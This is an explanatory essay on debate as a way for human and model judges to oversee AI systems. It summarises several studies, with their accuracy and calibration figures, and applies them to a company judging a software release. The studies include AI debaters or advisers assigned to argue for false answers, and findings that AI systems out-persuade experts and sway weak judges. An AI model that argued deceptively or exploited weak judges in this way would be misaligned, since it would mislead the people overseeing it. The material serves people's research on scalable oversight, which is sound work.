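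"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing real pixels, and the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits in the first test and between two in the debate. When the judge could again choose any digit, and every mistake counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won 74.4% of the time, which is still a clear gain. However, these players searched for their best moves with full access to the judge. Language models that have only been told to debate may play much less well.

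### Judges who lack information

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the first successful tests of debate using text. The debaters, mostly students who debated competitively, had read a science-fiction story that the judges had not, and could show the judges short verified quotations. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4 did the arguing, there was no clear difference between debate and consultancy, partly because its arguments for wrong answers were unconvincing.

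Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stronger debating models, chose their most persuasive arguments, and got better results:

| What the judge had | Model judges, right | Human judges, right |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. The verified quotations were essential because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could otherwise invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell.

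*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks with model judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, every judge except the weakest also did better with debate than alone. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped little or not at all. Giving the judge the article worked better than any debate about it, so the company should give its judge the test report and the database script as well as the arguments.

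A debate can still help a judge who already has all the information, if the critic is good enough. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model attempted programming problems or visual puzzles, another criticised its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five combinations of models, judges did better when they heard the critic as well as the solver, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. Criticism made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising errors and the judge tended to repeat the criticism instead of checking it.

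### People and models judging the same debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of human and model judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The researchers presented each debate in both orders, which made 200 versions.

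The analysis covered 507 people, each of whom judged only one session. Each person first chose between two general claims about the subject, for example whether supersonic aircraft exist, and about half chose the false one. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, once before reading and once after. One group questioned a single adviser instead of reading a debate. Another read a debate but then answered a different question about the same subject, to test whether any correction carried over.

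| | One adviser | Debate | Debate, then a related question |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 92 | 89 |
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% | 50.6% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% | 58.4% |
| Wrong answers before, right after (share of all people) | 20.0% | 20.7% | 20.2% |
| Right answers before, wrong after (share of all people) | 22.5% | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Mean confidence before | 57.4 | 58.2 | 53.1 |
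| Mean confidence after | 73.4 | 67.9 | 57.1 |

The adviser and the debate corrected about the same share of people, but the adviser also led many people to give up right answers, which the debate seldom did. The gain on related questions could be due to chance.

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% probably overstates the benefit, because that group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. Another 232 people read debates and answered again before discussing them with anyone. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among the 127 who would later talk with other people, and from 50.5% to 54.3% among the 105 who would later talk with two models. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching from a wrong answer to the right one and 25 doing the reverse, so the improvement looks real but closer to 10 points than 16.

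Debate's advantage over a single adviser is less certain. The main debate group and the adviser group differed by about 9 points in final accuracy, with a standard error of nearly 8. After the debate, people who began with a false general belief were still right only 44.4% of the time, up from 20.0%.

### Better calibrated, or only more persuaded?

People became more confident after both a debate and advice from one side, but only the debate made them more accurate. If we read the ratings as probabilities, average overconfidence fell from 16.9 to 10.3 points after the debate and rose from 6.2 to 24.6 after the advice. The ratings may not be probabilities, since 0 meant "not at all confident", while somebody guessing between two statements has a 50% chance of being right. But if we treat 0 as a 50% chance and 100 as certainty, overconfidence still falls after the debate and rises after the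 advice.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's advice is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. An ordinary chatbot usually argues for the answer it considers right, so the harm should be smaller than in these experiments, but it could still be considerable when the chatbot is wrong. When Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose its answer, judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong choices. In debates, judges were much better at noticing wrong choices, though slightly worse at accepting right ones.

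Judges' confidence after a debate also helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. In a pooled sample from Carro and colleagues, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 75.0% of those made with confidence of at least 85. The most confident judges were still wrong too often. Michael and colleagues found the same when they asked judges for explicit probabilities. Judges who were at least 95% sure after a debate were right only 88% of the time, although calibration error was lower after human debates (0.11) than after human consultancies (0.17). Khan and colleagues' human judges were also better calibrated after debates than after consultancies, but they were somewhat underconfident. The verified quotations and several weeks of practice may have helped them.

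Judges who discussed the debate in small groups became more confident but not more accurate. Among these 127 people, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while mean confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. Combining separate judgments worked better. Carro and colleagues put judges into 72 groups of three after the fact, and the groups' confidence-weighted votes were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. If the company can spare three managers, it should collect their estimates before they talk to each other.

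### What model judges did with the same debates

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 decisions from model judges. These are the results for the larger models when they judged without any special instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Confidence minus accuracy, before | Confidence minus accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +2.4 | −3.3 |
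| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | +3.1 | +5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.1 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | +0.8 | +5.7 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain was statistically significant. No model's average confidence changed by more than 1.4 points, even when its accuracy changed by five or six. Claude Sonnet 4 became more overconfident because it made more mistakes at nearly the same confidence.

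The models still ended far more accurate than the people, because they already knew most of the facts. A company choosing a judge should care more about final accuracy than about improvement, the subject of the paper's title. But no model has learned from its training data whether this update will fail on Friday, so a good score on general science is weak evidence of how well a model would judge the release.

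To study models that start out wrong, the researchers instructed half of the judges to hold the false general belief and half to hold the true one. Debate raised overall accuracy by 9.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.1 for GPT-4o, but did little for the other three models. In related tests with panels of judges, confidence depended more on whether an answer fit the judge's assigned belief than on whether it was true. Judges with the false belief were usually less confident when they were right than when they were wrong. This pattern may partly reflect obedience, because the researchers told judges both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave them good reasons.

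The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, mostly because it favoured whichever argument came first. It was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and 27.3% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect when tested with assigned beliefs.

Several limits apply to both people and models. The researchers wrote the statements, and no subject experts checked them. The questions needed specialist knowledge but little reasoning, and the debaters had no verified sources to quote.

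### A vote, a model or a person?

Nobody seems to have compared all three ways of deciding on the same debates, so this comparison draws on separate experiments:

| | Vote among the debaters | Model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Seldom much better than a vote without debate | High if the judge knows or can check the facts | Improves after debate; highest with verified quotations |
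| Calibration | Agreement can be mere copying | Confidence barely responds to the debate | Better than after one-sided advice, but often too sure at the top |
| Coherence | Gives an answer without shared reasons | Can write one consistent account, but may drop a dissenting reason | Same as for a model judge |
| Extra cost | Almost none | One more reading, or two to cancel out order effects | Several minutes of a person's time |

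The entries on coherence are the least certain because these experiments scored the judges' choices, not the text of a recommendation. The closest evidence on written advice comes from *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026). For each of 44 economics papers, its authors ranked three AI reports on it, one written in a single pass and two by debate systems. They preferred the single-pass report, although one of the debate systems had used about thirty times as many tokens. Gemini, judging in their place, would have ranked that system's report first. A model judge may therefore prefer text that is less helpful to the reader.

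People are open to persuasion too. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*). A debate puts a skilled persuader on each side, but this protects the judge only if one of them argues well for the right answer. Michael and colleagues examined wrong judgments from human debates. In almost half, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in a quarter, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

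Long debates may not be necessary, at least for model judges. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and Elasky and colleagues got most of the benefit from a single critique without rebuttals. Three rounds as long as those in Buenos Aires would still total at most 600 words. With $50,000 at risk on Friday, it is well worth having a manager read that much and check the restoration time. A company with thousands of small decisions a day would need a model judge, which it should first test on past cases with the arguments in both orders.
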